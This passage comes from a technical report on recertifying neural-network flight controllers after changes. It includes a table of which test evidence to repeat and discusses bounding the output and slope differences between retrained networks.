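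When engineers change conventional software, they trace which functions the change affects and repeat the tests for those. This breaks down with a network because retraining can alter every weight. Even repeating the training with nothing changed except the random numbers can turn a good controller into a bad one, as Jansen's failed runs show. Other changes reopen less of the evidence:

| Change | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that can stand |
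|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights, same layers | Everything measured or calculated with the old weights, including flight tests | Requirements, aircraft model, network code, and a monitor and backup that made no assumptions about the network |
| Same weights, new flight computer | Timing, output comparison, and tests sensitive to delay | Proofs whose assumed delay and rounding still hold |
| Same weights, fewer digits | Output comparison, drift tests, slope limit and proofs | Requirements, aircraft model and training record |
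| Same network, new reference model | Handling qualities and peak loads | Margins at the operating points already tested |
| Same network, modified aircraft | Aircraft model and all closed-loop results | Slope limit and network code |

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance, any change to the computer running the model requires an analysis of which objectives to reassess, even if the model's weights stay the same.

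The supplier may save some work after retraining by proving that the new network stays close to the old one. A network verifier can treat both as one calculation and bound the difference between their outputs. If the outputs of Jansen's old and new networks never differed by more than 0.01 for the same readings, the commanded elevator speeds would differ by at most 0.2 degrees per second. The assessor could treat this difference as a small disturbance when reusing an earlier proof of limits on the aircraft's motion.

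Stability margins need a further check, because an output difference of 0.01 over an input change of 0.001 adds a slope of 10, which could eliminate a margin. The supplier has to bound the difference in slope as well, or measure the margins again. Flight tests can then concentrate on the conditions where the two networks differ most, but the authority has to agree in advance how large a difference requires a full repeat.
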